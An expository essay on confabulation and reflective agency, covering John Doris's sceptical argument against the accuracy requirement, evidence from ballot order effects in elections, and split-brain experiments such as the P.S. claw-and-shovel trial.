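# Confabulation and Reflective Agency: Whether Acting as an Agent Requires Knowing One's Own Motives

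## Theories that tie agency to accurate reflection, and what confabulation means

Reflective agency is the capacity to step back from one's motives, think about them and act on the result. Many philosophers hold that this capacity makes a person's actions her own. Some also require the reflection to be accurate, so she must be right about what moves her. Confabulation challenges this requirement. Clinicians use the word for the sincere but baseless stories that some patients tell about themselves, and psychologists have since reported that healthy people also give confident but mistaken accounts of why they acted. In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), the philosopher John Doris used this research to argue that people can act as responsible agents without knowing their own motives.

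The ideal that Doris attacks is old. In her review of *Talking to Our Selves*, Esch connects it with the Delphic maxim "Know thyself" and points out that it appeals to people well beyond philosophy, who admire the thoughtful and praise those who know who they are.

### Causes, stated reasons and justifying reasons

A diner leaves a waiter a large tip. When her companion asks why, she says that the service was quick. That answer is her stated reason. The cause of the tip is whatever in her psychology produced it. She may have noticed the quick service and wanted to reward it. Or the sun may have just come out and put her in a good mood, in which case she would have left as much for a slow waiter. A justifying reason is a consideration that she would be willing to offer in defence of what she did. She would offer the quick service, but probably not the sunshine, even if someone showed her that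 it had caused the tip.

If the quick service led her to tip, the cause of the tip, the reason she states and the reason that justifies it are the same. If the sunshine led her to tip, her stated reason is still a good justification, but it played no part in causing the tip, and she would not defend the actual cause as a reason. The food may well have come quickly, so her remark about the service may still be true, but she is wrong that she tipped because of it.

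A justifying reason in this sense is subjective. Doris, in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2018), asks only whether the person would be willing to treat the consideration as a justification, not whether it is a good one. A landlord who turns tenants away for their skin colour, and says so when asked, has a justifying reason in this sense, though a vile one. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, draws a similar distinction. Parkinson's disease can be the reason why someone trembles without being a reason for him to tremble. Velleman also defines the reason *for which* someone acted as a consideration that explains the action because the person responded to it as if it justified the action, whether or not it did. The diner claims that quick service was her reason in this last sense, but in the sunshine version she is wrong.

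A person can regret a cause of her behaviour and still accept it as a reason. Doris admits to eating salt-caramel donuts against his better judgment. He does not think this poses a special problem for his agency, because he likes donuts and accepts pleasure as a reason for eating. The desire that overwhelms his judgment is recognisably his. Sunshine bypasses the diner's judgment rather than overwhelming it, and she could probably have discounted its influence easily had she known about it. Doris bases a sceptical argument about agency on causes like sunshine.

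### Purposive behaviour and morally responsible agency

In psychology, "agent" often means anything that moves with a purpose. Doris mentions research in which infants seemed to treat an unfamiliar object, an "agentive blob", as an agent if it showed signs of perceiving, communicating and pursuing goals. Honeybees do all of these things. Someone stung by a bee may reasonably be angry about the sting, but not at the bee. If a dinner companion jabs her with a fork in a fit of temper, she may reasonably be angry at him. The philosopher P. F. Strawson called such responses to people "reactive attitudes", which include resentment, indignation, gratitude and admiration. Morally responsible agency is the kind of self-direction that makes these attitudes appropriate.

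The diner clearly acted purposively, since she meant to leave a tip, chose the amount and put it on the table. But the sunshine's influence raises doubt about whether the waiter has reason to thank her or just benefited from the good weather.

### Reflectivism and the accuracy requirement

Doris uses *reflectivism* for the view that exercising agency consists in judgment and behaviour ordered by self-conscious reflection about what to think and do. He treats the *accuracy requirement*, the claim that this reflection must be correct, as its usual corollary. Together, these claims require a person to identify the beliefs, desires and other states that bear on her decision, decide in light of them, and act accordingly. If she says she did something because it was right, her judgment that it was right must appear in a true causal explanation of what she did.

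Philosophers disagree about how many of them hold the second claim. Valerie Tiberius, whom Doris quotes, comes close to stating it when she says that someone who does not know her deepest motivations lacks something she would need to deliberate well. But this is a remark about deliberating *well*, and a person may deliberate badly and still be responsible for the outcome. Vargas (2018) makes the point more generally in *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values*. Doris reads reflectivism as a psychological doctrine about what human agency consists in, but Vargas thinks its defenders are better read as describing an ideal, on which the best form of agency is accurately reflective and lesser forms are still agency. Evidence that people are often wrong about themselves bears directly on the psychological doctrine but much less on the ideal, because accurate reflection can be an ideal even if people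 rarely achieve it.

Christine Korsgaard, David Velleman, Richard Moran and Harry Frankfurt all connect agency with some relation that a person has to her own attitudes, but they disagree about which relation.

**Korsgaard on endorsing an impulse.** Korsgaard (2024), in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures that Doris cites from the 1996 book edition, starts from the structure of the human mind. An animal attends to the world, while a person can also attend to her own perceptions and desires. Once she has a desire in view, she has some distance from it and must ask whether it is really a reason to act. While she is reflecting, she cannot go forward without an answer, and to call the desire a reason is to say that it has passed this scrutiny. Korsgaard does not assume that the mind is transparent. She denies that introspection yields certain knowledge and thinks that what we know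 of our own mental states is no more certain than anything else. She also says that the test an impulse must pass is not one of knowledge or truth, but this means only that endorsing a desire is not a matter of detecting some property of goodness in it. It leaves open whether the person must have the right desire in view. Presumably she must, at least roughly, since a diner who approves of her wish to reward quick service has not thereby approved of tipping because the sun is out. Korsgaard therefore seems to demand accuracy without saying so, though her account needs only the more modest condition that the impulse someone endorses be the one she acts on.

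Of the four theories, Velleman's gives self-knowledge the most explicit role. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) holds that to act for a reason is to do what would make sense to oneself, given what one knows of one's motives and circumstances. Someone interested in jazz can go to nightclubs out of that interest, but he can also go *on the grounds of* it, because the interest makes his going intelligible to him. Agents act on such grounds because they have a standing motive to understand what they are doing. From moment to moment, Velleman says, the agent does nothing until he knows that he is going to do it. He is also inclined to do what he thinks he will do, so the thought helps to bring about the action.

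That makes this kind of accuracy unusual, because the agent can achieve it partly by living up to his own description of himself. Thinking of himself as shy, or as keen on jazz, may help make him so, although, as Velleman adds, thinking that he is Napoleon will not. If the diner thought "this is for the quick service" as she reached for her purse, the thought may have helped cause the tip, and her answer is then not simply false. A story that first occurs to her when her companion asks comes too late to have had that effect.

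Velleman also accepts that people get their motives wrong. He discusses a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had volunteers do a very tedious task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next volunteer that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 came to believe that the task had been enjoyable, while those paid $20 still thought it tedious. On Velleman's preferred reading, the real pressure to lie came from the experimenter's authority, which the volunteers did not recognise. Twenty dollars seemed to them enough to explain the lie, but one dollar did not, so the poorly paid group invented a liking for the task and attributed it to their earlier selves. Velleman takes this as indirect evidence for his theory, since he thinks people invent motives out of the same wish for self-understanding that guides them when they act well.

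It is less clear than Doris's use of Velleman suggests that this kind of error would cancel agency on Velleman's view. Velleman compares the aim that makes something an action to the aim of a game. A football player has to be trying to win, but he can lose and still have played. By that analogy, an agent has to be seeking self-understanding but can presumably fail to get it on a given occasion and still act. Velleman also says that he is describing "full-blooded" action, a paradigm that other behaviour approximates to varying degrees.

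In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran contrasts two ways of answering a question about one's own attitudes. A person asked whether she believes it will rain can examine herself for evidence, as a therapist might, but ordinarily she looks at the sky. By settling whether it will rain, she settles what she believes. Her statement "I believe it will rain" is then an avowal, meaning that it expresses a commitment rather than just reporting a finding. Doris fairly counts Moran among the Kantians who associate practical rationality with reflection. But on Moran's account, the speaker is right about her belief because she has just made up her mind, so she needs no skill at self-observation. She does need her attitudes to follow her deliberation. Someone who concludes that her brother deserves her trust but goes on distrusting him has lost the authority Moran describes. Moran claims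 much less about knowledge of causes. A diner can decide by deliberating whether quick service deserves a large tip, but she can't determine that way whether quick service is what led her to leave one ten minutes ago.

Harry Frankfurt's view is one of what Killmister calls theories of endorsement, on which an action is autonomous insofar as the agent approves in some way of the desire behind it, for instance by having a second-order desire towards it. For Frankfurt, a person is someone who has second-order volitions, meaning that she wants particular desires to be the ones that move her to act. He calls a creature that has none a wanton, a term Korsgaard borrows while acknowledging that the two accounts are similar. Frankfurt does not explicitly require accurate self-knowledge, but on his account someone acts with the will she wants only if the desire she sides with is the one that moves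 her. She could meet this condition without being able to say what moves her, and even by luck. In practice, though, a person who is mistaken about her motive will often side with a desire that does not move her, so mistakes about motives threaten his account as well.

### Confabulation, lying, self-deception and error

Confabulation here means a sincere but ill-grounded account of one's own past, state or motives. Clinical cases can be extravagant, as when a patient with a paralysed arm says arthritis keeps it from moving. The diner's confabulation is unremarkable, which is partly why it is hard to spot.

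If she knows that she tipped heavily to impress her companion, and talks about the service to hide it, she is lying. If she has every sign of having wanted to impress him, but finds the thought embarrassing and steers herself towards a kinder explanation, she is deceiving herself, because a motive keeps the false belief in place despite the evidence she has. In the sunshine case, the weather never occurred to her as a possible cause, so she is not avoiding anything. A simple mistake, such as thinking that the food took ten minutes when it took thirty, is an error about the restaurant that a clock would correct. When she confabulates, she is wrong about herself, and she answers as confidently as if she had looked inward and found the answer.

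Doris thinks that wishful reasoning, especially the tendency to overrate oneself, probably lies behind many mistaken self-reports, so much of the confabulation in healthy people may shade into self-deception. An ill-grounded explanation can still be true. The diner might have no real access to her motive, cite the quick service because that is what people say, and happen to be right. So a finding that people confabulate does not by itself establish that they were wrong about their motives. To establish that, an experimenter has to know independently what the cause was.

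Doris prefers the word *rationalization* for what healthy people do, because he thinks the parallels between them and patients are imperfect. He uses the word without its usual suggestion of bad faith. A rationalization in his sense is a performance, typically verbal, that presents judgment or behaviour as rational, such as saying "I meant to do that" or "I had my reasons." It may be true or false. A diner who credits her generosity to quick service is rationalizing whether the service or the sun actually caused it. Doris needs a term that covers both cases because he is interested in what such talk does for people, whether or not it is accurate.

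Most of the experiments record what people say after they have acted, while Korsgaard and Moran are mainly concerned with what people think as they decide. A false explanation afterwards is evidence of a false view beforehand only if both have the same source, and in some cases the person may have had no view beforehand. With that caution, the question for each case is whether an action is still a person's own, in the sense that makes praise or blame appropriate, when she sincerely gives a reason that did not move her and would not defend what did.

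## Ballot order effects and Doris's argument against reflectivism

Candidates listed first on a ballot tend to get more votes, though hardly anyone would defend a vote by citing the order of the names. Doris uses this finding as an example of a cause that people would not accept as a reason. The example is useful because some places set the order by lottery, which lets researchers separate the effect of position from everything else about a candidate.

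### How much first place is worth

In 1975 the California Supreme Court struck down ballots that put incumbents first or listed candidates alphabetically. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, the court accepted that the top position brings a significant advantage. California officials now draw the 26 letters at random before each election and list candidates by the shuffled alphabet, so a candidate's place in the draw doesn't depend on her money, record or party. The draw for the 1988 primary began W, O, K, so the starting order put a Wilson above an Olsen.

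Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, give the best recent estimate, from 29,076 Californian local elections between 1995 and 2021. After allowing for the number of candidates, they find that being listed first adds 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. The raw gap is much larger, with first-listed candidates averaging 33% of the vote and the others 22.9%, but most of it has nothing to do with voters' psychology. Half the candidates in a two-way race are listed first, compared with a tenth of those in a ten-way race, so first-listed candidates come disproportionately from small fields, where everyone's share is larger.

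The advantage is largest in races for offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board, and small and statistically insignificant in races for mayor. Among non-incumbents, it is larger for non-white candidates (1.9 points) than for white candidates (1.2 points). Freeder and colleagues argue that many voters faced with unfamiliar names settle for the first one that seems acceptable, and that being listed first draws attention to candidates these voters might otherwise have overlooked.

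Older research mostly agrees on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Miller and Krosnick (1998) analysed the 1992 elections in Ohio, where the order of candidates' names rotated from precinct to precinct. They found reliable effects in 48% of 118 races, nearly always favouring the first name and averaging 2.5 percent. The effects were stronger where the ballot gave no party labels and the race had received little publicity. Meredith and Salant (2013) cite an estimate of about one point for Australia. Blom Hansen et al. (2014) also found position effects in Danish local and regional elections, where voters can simply choose a party.

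Doris cites a chapter in which Jon Krosnick, Joanne Miller and Michael Tichy reported a much larger figure. George W. Bush's share of the 2000 presidential vote in California, they wrote, was 9.5 points higher where he was listed first than where he was listed last. There is good reason to doubt this figure. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, point out that for statewide offices California draws only one random ordering of the alphabet per election and rotates the names through 80 districts in a fixed sequence. With five candidates, each would come first in every fifth district. If the districts that listed Bush first happened to lean towards him, he would seem to gain from his position. Testing many candidates one at a time also makes it likely that a few large effects will appear by chance.

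To get round this, Ho and Imai pooled 473 candidates in 80 races between 1978 and 2002. They found no detectable effect on major-party candidates in general elections. In primaries, where a party label can't help voters choose, major-party candidates generally gained one to three points, and the order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the races. *How Much is Enough?* (Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen 2005) likewise found little systematic evidence of an advantage in California's 1998 general election. So position probably has little effect on a voter who already knows which party she wants for governor, and more on one who has never heard of any candidate for the water board.

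Campaigns, rather than voters, might be responsible for the effect. A candidate who learned that she would appear last might work harder in that district. Ho and Imai think this explanation is unlikely, because the draw takes place after nearly all candidates have declared and been certified. If they are right, the effect arises mainly when the voter looks at the ballot.

### An illustrative election

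Suppose a school-board candidate gets 52 votes in every 100 when her name comes first on the ballot and 50 when it does not. If being listed first lost her no votes, it won her 2 of the 52. Those two voters would have chosen someone else if the lottery had not put her first, and the other 50 would have voted for her anyway. All 52 may sincerely say that they liked her experience in schools. Comparing elections shows that there are two such voters but not who they are, because nobody can rerun the election for one person with the names reversed. For any particular supporter, we can say only that there is about a 4% chance that ballot order decided their vote.

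A net gain gives only the minimum number of people who voted for a candidate because of her position. Some people may distrust the first name on a list. If first place cost the candidate three votes, it must have won her five to produce a net gain of two, so 5 of her 52 supporters voted for her because of the lottery. This is plausible, since Alvarez and colleagues found that some candidates lost votes by appearing first.

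Election returns establish that ballot order, which few voters would defend as a reason for their choice, decides some votes. They are not evidence of confabulation, because they do not record what voters thought or said.

### The sceptical argument

Doris builds an argument on causes of this kind, which he calls defeaters. It can be set out in six steps:

1. A defeater is a psychological cause of someone's behaviour that she is unaware of and would not accept as a reason justifying that behaviour if she knew of it.
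2. If a defeater produced a piece of behaviour, the behaviour was not an exercise of morally responsible agency.
3. We may hold someone responsible for a piece of behaviour only if we can rule out defeaters with moral confidence.
4. Defeaters are a live possibility for any given piece of behaviour.
5. Neither the feeling of being in control nor introspection can rule them out.
6. So we are not justified in holding anyone responsible for any given piece of behaviour.

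Whether something counts as a defeater depends on what the person herself would accept as a reason. If a voter thinks the lottery that sets the ballot order expresses God's will, and would cite a candidate's ballot position as her reason for choosing him, then his position is not a defeater for her. It is a defeater for nearly everyone else.

The second premise brings in reflectivism, the view that agency consists in accurate reflection guiding behaviour. If ballot position tipped a voter's choice, her judgment about the candidate's experience did not settle her vote, although she thinks it did. A reflectivist must then say that her agency failed on this occasion. Reactive attitudes such as gratitude also seem misplaced, because a candidate who thanks this voter for her confidence is thanking her for something that the lottery for ballot order brought about.

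In the third premise, moral confidence is the degree of assurance, short of certainty, that someone needs before treating another person as responsible, with whatever praise, blame or punishment that involves. A judge presumably needs more of it to send someone to prison than a candidate needs to send a thank-you card. The premise puts the burden of proof on whoever attributes responsibility, and it is easiest to accept where blame would do serious harm.

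Philosophers have long argued that no one can know there is an external world, because an evil demon could be causing all our experiences. Most people feel entitled to ignore the demon, since nothing suggests that he exists. Doris models his argument on this kind of scepticism and cites the philosopher Bryan Frances's work on when a sceptical hypothesis is "live", but he rests the fourth premise on evidence. Researchers have measured ballot order effects in thousands of elections, and Doris also draws on a finding that people cheat less when facing a picture of a pair of eyes. He infers that, for all anyone knows, a given decision may contain "any number of rationally and ethically arbitrary influences".

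The illustrative election supports the fifth premise most directly. The two voters whom ballot position swayed do not feel that anything swayed them. Like the other 50, they looked at the list, found a name they liked and marked it, and if they search their memories, they will recall the same thoughts about schools. A feeling of control is no better a test than memory. Doris cites the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on the "illusion of control", which documents such feelings in games of pure chance.

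Doris avoids the sceptical conclusion by giving up the accuracy requirement. His own theory bases agency on people's values and on conversation with others. The argument is most convincing if we read the second premise as a commitment of his opponents, since anyone who accepts it along with the other premises ends up a sceptic. Philosophers can reject the premise if they treat accurate reflection as an ideal, as Vargas suggests reflectivists should, or if they think it is enough for a person to be *able* to correct for such influences.

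None of the six steps states how common defeaters are. Doris says the important question is how to rule them out, not how often they occur. Similarly, a wine merchant who learns that someone has tampered with an unknown number of his bottles can't vouch for any one of them, even if he doesn't believe that most are bad. But if he learned that only one bottle in ten thousand was affected, he could reasonably sell one. Doris's argument therefore doesn't need an estimate of how common defeaters are, although a trustworthy and very low estimate would answer it.

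### Bypassing and weakness of will

Defeaters differ from weakness of will, the problem of acting against one's better judgment, which has worried philosophers since antiquity. Suppose a weak-willed voter thinks the second candidate on the list is the best but votes for the third, an old friend, because she can't bear to let him down. She feels the conflict between her judgment and her loyalty, and acts on her loyalty. Afterwards she may be ashamed of the vote, but she knows why she cast it and recognises the loyalty as hers. Like Doris with his donuts, she acted on something she counts as a reason, though not her best one.

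The voter swayed by ballot order felt no conflict. The order bypassed her judgment, as the sunshine bypassed the diner's. More willpower would not have helped her, since she had no temptation to resist, but knowing about the effect might have. She could then have read the list from the bottom up or looked up the candidates at home. A weak-willed person often already knows what is influencing them and gives in anyway.

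Bypassing can be partial. The voter would presumably have rejected a first-listed candidate whose statement appalled her, so her judgment helped screen out unacceptable candidates. Ballot position then determined which of the acceptable candidates she chose. Partial bypassing is still enough for Doris's purposes if the question is why the voter preferred this candidate to her rivals.

### Small effects, and effects that cancel out

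*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Doris's summary of his book with short commentaries by other scholars, several of whom thought him too gloomy. In his response, *Collaborating agents*, Doris (2018) amends parts of the sceptical challenge but maintains that some commentators took it too lightly.

An obvious objection to the sceptical argument is that many arbitrary influences are small and may cancel out. A shift of one or two percentage points in the vote seems like weak grounds for doubting human agency. Doris's first answer is that statistically small effects can have large consequences for a society, an argument he cites from Anthony Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek. This is true, and such effects can decide a close election, but their social consequences have little to do with whether a particular voter acted as an agent.

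Two further considerations help Doris more. First, a small average effect can be decisive for some individuals. Position made a difference of two points in the illustrative election because it decided two people's votes and had no effect on most of the others. Second, small influences can accumulate. If ten independent influences each tipped the same share of the candidate's supporters as position did in the example, 2 in 52, then about a third of those supporters would have voted as they did because of at least one of them. Nobody knows whether ten is a realistic number or whether such influences are independent, and Doris's argument relies on that ignorance.

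Arbitrary influences can cancel in two ways. Some voters may favour the first name while others avoid it, leaving the totals unchanged. This doesn't help the objection, because it means that *more* people voted as they did because of position. Or two influences may offset each other within one person, as when position draws her to one candidate and a pleasant photograph draws her equally to another, so that her own judgment decides her vote. The objection has force here, because she votes as she would have without either influence. But no one has shown that arbitrary influences generally balance in this way, and someone who wants to hold her responsible would need to know that they balanced on this occasion.

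People may also differ in how easily such influences sway them. Doris grants that this could weaken the challenge, and he cites a 1988 study by Robert Cramer and colleagues on how competence reduces the bystander effect, the tendency to help less when other people are present. A nurse who would attend to an injured man whether or not others were watching gives us some reason for confidence in her. But resistance in one setting is weak evidence of resistance in another. A competent nurse may know nothing about the candidates for water board, and so could still be swayed by their order on the ballot.

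### Whether influences are both arbitrary and powerful

May (2018), in *A limited skeptical threat*, grants Doris that people reflect less than philosophers suppose, but doubts that arbitrary causes drive much of what they do. He thinks that to cast doubt on agency generally, Doris would have to show that genuinely arbitrary factors substantially influence most choices, and that the evidence rarely shows a factor to be both genuinely arbitrary and a substantial influence.

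Some influences are clearly arbitrary but weak. Feeling queasy from food poisoning may make someone judge theft slightly more harshly, but most people refrain from embezzling because they think it unfair or harmful, and they would do so without the queasiness. Clearly powerful influences are often less arbitrary than they look. People in a hurry are much less likely to help a stranger, but someone who walked past a man picking up his papers might well say, without embarrassment, that she was late. May suggests that the pictures of eyes may remind people of reasons to be honest that they already accept. He also cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which the effect was small and soon faded.

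Ballot order is both arbitrary and decisive for the voters it tips, so it does not fit neatly among May's weak but arbitrary influences. May could reply that it is less arbitrary than it looks. On Ho and Imai's account, reading about each further candidate takes effort, and a voter stops when the likely benefit is too small to justify it. She could then defend her choice by saying, "She seemed good enough, and I had twelve more races to get through." That is a respectable reason to stop reading, and a reason to vote for the first candidate rather than for nobody, but it is not a reason to prefer her to an equally acceptable candidate further down. May's reply therefore covers only the voter who knows that she is saving effort. A voter who says she chose the *best* candidate, thinking she compared them all, is still wrong about what she did.

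Doris can also reject May's demand for evidence about "most choices", because the sceptical argument does not depend on a claim about frequency. May anticipates this reply and thinks Doris would have to give up too much to make it. If the mere possibility of defeaters is enough, he says, Doris did not need the experiments, since anyone can imagine a case in which arbitrary causes systematically mislead us. Such an argument would also imply that we do not know whether defeaters moved us, whereas Doris wants to say that they often do.

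The first complaint gives too little weight to the difference between an invented possibility and one supported by evidence. The merchant has no reason to worry about poison until he hears that someone has been in the cellar. The second complaint is stronger. Doris's summary of his book describes people as "routinely mistaken" about the origins of their behaviour, and election results fall far short of showing this. If he claims only that the accuracy requirement would leave us unable to justify everyday attributions of responsibility, he needs just enough evidence to make defeaters a serious possibility. But if he claims that people characteristically fail to meet the requirement, he needs to give May an estimate.

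### Whether practical success answers the sceptic

Lambert and Dennett (2018), in *Getting by with a little help from our friends*, are sympathetic to Doris's social account of agency but think that what they call "goofy influences" support scepticism less straightforwardly than he suggests. People generally manage to catch trains, raise children and keep promises, which would be surprising if every stray influence could disrupt their plans.

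Doris accepts that practical success might soften the challenge, but how far it does depends on whether an arbitrary influence would cause noticeable failure. A chess player who chose moves by the colour of the nearest spectator's hat would soon lose, so a long run of wins is good evidence that she responds to the position on the board. A voter gets no such feedback. If ballot order tips her towards one of two competent candidates, the school board runs as well as before and she never finds out. Purposive behaviour can also succeed without morally responsible agency, as it does in Doris's honeybees. Practical success is therefore evidence against the idea that arbitrary causes pervade everything people do. But it is weak evidence about the many choices in which several options would have turned out fine, and people often praise and blame one another for such choices.

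### Arbitrary causes behind every action

The most radical objection, made by Ward and Machery (2018) in *"Defeaters" don't matter*, is that what Doris calls defeaters are present in every action and do not prevent agency. Every action has some causes that the agent would not count as reasons. A voter needs oxygen to mark her ballot, for example, but she would not offer it as a justification. If one such cause were enough to cancel agency, nobody would ever have exercised it, and Doris would not need evidence from elections to show this.

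Doris counts only psychological causes as defeaters, which rules out oxygen but does not solve the problem. Suppose rain put a voter in a mood to stay at home, where she read a leaflet about the candidate's twenty years as a teacher and decided to vote for the candidate. The mood was a psychological cause of her vote, and she would not cite it as a reason. Yet her vote seems entirely her own, because the mood led her to a consideration that she does accept. A plausible definition of a defeater has to exclude such causes, but it will then also exclude some of Doris's own examples. If May is right that pictures of eyes remind people of their commitment to honesty, those pictures also influence people by leading them to a consideration they accept.

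Ballot position may also give a voter real reasons for her choice, by leading her to read about the first candidate's merits. But the leaflet reader might still have backed the teacher after reading about everyone else, whereas a voter swayed by position would have been just as impressed by any acceptable candidate the lottery had put first. This suggests a narrower test, on which an arbitrary cause threatens a person's agency if she would have acted differently without it and nothing she accepts as a reason accounts for the difference. Position affects the thinking of all 52 supporters in the example, but on this test it is a defeater for only two of them.

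The narrower test protects the second premise from Ward and Machery's objection but makes the fourth harder to support. Doris would now need evidence that an arbitrary factor changed what people did, not just that it played some part in their decisions. Elections with randomised ballot order provide that evidence for groups of voters, but not for any particular voter.

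## A split-brain patient explains a choice his speaking hemisphere did not make

Ballot lotteries show that an arbitrary cause tipped some votes, but nobody asked those voters to explain their choices. In experiments on split-brain patients, the experimenter knows what caused an individual patient's choice, because she showed him the cause, and she can then ask him why he made it.

### Showing a picture to half a brain

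The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres, the largest connection between the two halves of the brain. In severe epilepsy, a seizure that starts on one side can spread across it to the other. When drugs failed, surgeons sometimes cut the band to contain the seizures. The operation has little noticeable effect on daily life. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reports that patients behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged, apart from some odd incidents soon after surgery.

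To find the effects, an experimenter has to control which hemisphere receives information. The right hemisphere processes what lies to the left of where a person is looking and controls the left hand (Gazzaniga, 1998). The left hemisphere processes what lies to the right and controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. This division hardly matters in an intact brain because information crosses the callosum almost at once.

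P.S. was a right-handed boy who had convulsions at about age two and severe seizures again from age ten. Surgeons cut his entire corpus callosum in January 1976. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes how he was tested. He sat about a metre from a screen and stared at a central dot while a slide projector with an electronic shutter flashed words to one side of it for 100 to 150 milliseconds. That is too short for the eyes to move to the word, so only one hemisphere received it.

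P.S. was unusual because his right hemisphere could use a good deal of language, though it could not speak. The experimenters would ask a question aloud with the key words missing, then flash those words to the left of the dot. When they asked "Who...?" and flashed "are you", P.S. picked out Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand, and spelled "Paul". When they asked in the same way what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile race", although he usually said aloud that he would be a draftsman. He could not name the flashed words on any of these trials.

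LeDoux and colleagues concluded that P.S.'s right hemisphere had a consciousness of its own, with feelings and plans. They also warned that his case showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does.

### The claw, the snow and the shovel

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported their best-known test of P.S. in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). It went like this:

1. P.S. looked at the dot. A chicken claw flashed up on the right, so the hemisphere that controlled his speech received it. A snowy scene flashed up on the left at the same moment and reached only his right hemisphere.
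2. He then looked over a set of picture cards, in full view, and pointed to the ones that went with what he had seen.
3. With his right hand he pointed to a chicken, and with his left hand to a shovel. Each was the best match for the picture that the hemisphere controlling that hand had received.
4. Gazzaniga and LeDoux asked him why he had picked those cards. He answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

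The explanation is quite good, given the information available to his speaking hemisphere. P.S. could see his left hand on the shovel, and he remembered the claw. A bystander who had seen only the claw might also have suggested the chicken shed, but as a guess, whereas P.S. stated it as a fact about why he had chosen the card. Gazzaniga and LeDoux wrote that he did this kind of thing repeatedly.

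Written commands produced similar answers. Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, a textbook chapter, describes what can happen when an experimenter flashes "Walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient gets up and walks. Asked why, he says he is going into the house to get a Coke, rather than that he has no idea. He may well then fetch the drink, making his stated plan true, but his answer is still a false account of why he stood up.

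Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, saw something like this in TJ, a woman with a completely severed corpus callosum. With her right hand, she could not arrange four coloured blocks into a square, let alone copy a pattern with them. After struggling for a while, she said something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and copied five of six patterns correctly. Bekir and colleagues call the observation anecdotal because TJ attempted only two patterns with her right hand.

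Gazzaniga attributes P.S.'s explanation to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere. In an interview with Big Think, he describes it as a special system that explains people's actions and moods after they occur. On this view, everyone's interpreter is always at work, and the surgery only deprived P.S.'s of information it would normally have had.

The trials are good evidence that people can construct explanations in this way, but weaker evidence that the left hemisphere has a system dedicated to doing so. Only the left hemisphere controls speech in most of these patients, so a spoken explanation has to come from there, whether or not the right hemisphere does anything comparable. Paul Corballis has proposed a right-hemisphere interpreter for visual perception. The answers might also come from a general ability to work out why people do things, which P.S. would have used in the same way to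 explain a stranger's choice of a shovel.

Split-brain patients do not always make up a story when their speaking hemisphere lacks information. P.S. could not name the words flashed to his right hemisphere and did not pretend to. When Bekir and colleagues put an object in TJ's left hand, she said she felt nothing. Patients mostly invent explanations when they have visibly done something and someone asks why. Perhaps people find it easier to admit that they did not see a picture than to admit that they do not know why they are pointing at a shovel.

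### Memory loss, denied paralysis and failed checking

Long before anyone tested P.S., clinicians were writing about confabulation in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome. The syndrome usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of thiamine, and patients lose the ability to form new memories. Asked about yesterday, a patient who has been in hospital for months may say that he went to the office and had lunch with a colleague. Often these events did happen, but years earlier.

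Other patients deny that they are paralysed, usually after a stroke in the right hemisphere that has disabled the left arm. A patient asked to raise the arm may say that she has, or that she is tired or her shoulder is sore. This may be partly because the stroke also damaged the regions that would have detected the problem. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* makes this point about neglect, a related condition in which patients ignore everything on their left. The right hemisphere attends to both sides of space but the left hemisphere attends only to the right side, so after damage to the right parietal lobe no part of the brain attends to the left side.

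The philosopher William Hirstein proposed a common mechanism for such cases in *Brain Fiction* (2005). He thinks confabulation takes two failures. First, damage to memory or perception produces a baseless belief. Then the frontal lobe processes that would normally test and reject the belief fail to do so. A healthy person may also have a vivid impression of having had lunch yesterday with a friend who died last year, but she will realise this is impossible and say nothing, whereas a confabulating patient will feel no doubt and report the lunch.

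The course of Korsakoff's syndrome gives Hirstein some support. Patients often stop confabulating as the illness goes on, while their memory stays just as bad, so memory loss can't be the whole cause. Blindsight also supports him. *A little history goes a long way* groups it with amnesia and the split brain as conditions in which what patients can do differs from what they can report. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they cannot see part of the scene, yet they can often point to objects there. They typically say that they are guessing. Like P.S., they lack access to the cause of their success, but they know that they lack it.

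P.S. fits the account less well. There is no obvious reason to think that the operation damaged his ability to test a belief. His explanation would have passed any test his left hemisphere could have applied, because only his right hemisphere had the information that refuted it. Frontal damage would explain why someone persists with a story that he has the evidence to reject. P.S.'s left hemisphere had no such evidence, apart from knowing that he was in a split-brain experiment, which should perhaps have made him more cautious.

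### One mind or two

Discover's *The last of the split brain patients* reports that most of the studies rely on a dozen or so patients, who are getting old. Surgeons now rarely perform the full operation. The patients also differ in how much of the connecting tissue their surgeons cut and in how much language the right hemisphere supports. P.S. had exceptional language ability in his right hemisphere.

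In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook account that a split-brain patient can respond to a picture on the left only with his left hand, and to a picture on the right only with his right hand or in words. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Neither could compare a picture on the left with one on the right, as the textbooks predict, but both could report with either hand or in words that something had appeared anywhere in view. Pinto and colleagues concluded that these patients' perception is divided but that each is still one conscious person.

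Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres may be cueing each other. What one hemisphere processes can prompt a tiny movement of the eyes or face, which the other can use as a signal. After years of practice, a patient could look unified without being so. One of Gazzaniga's favourite stories, repeated in Discover, shows how hard it is to keep the hemispheres apart. He flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient drew a smiling face with his right hand. The left hemisphere, which controls that hand, had received only "face", so on the strict textbook picture the drawing should not have included a smile. Either some information crossed between the hemispheres or the patient drew the smile by chance.

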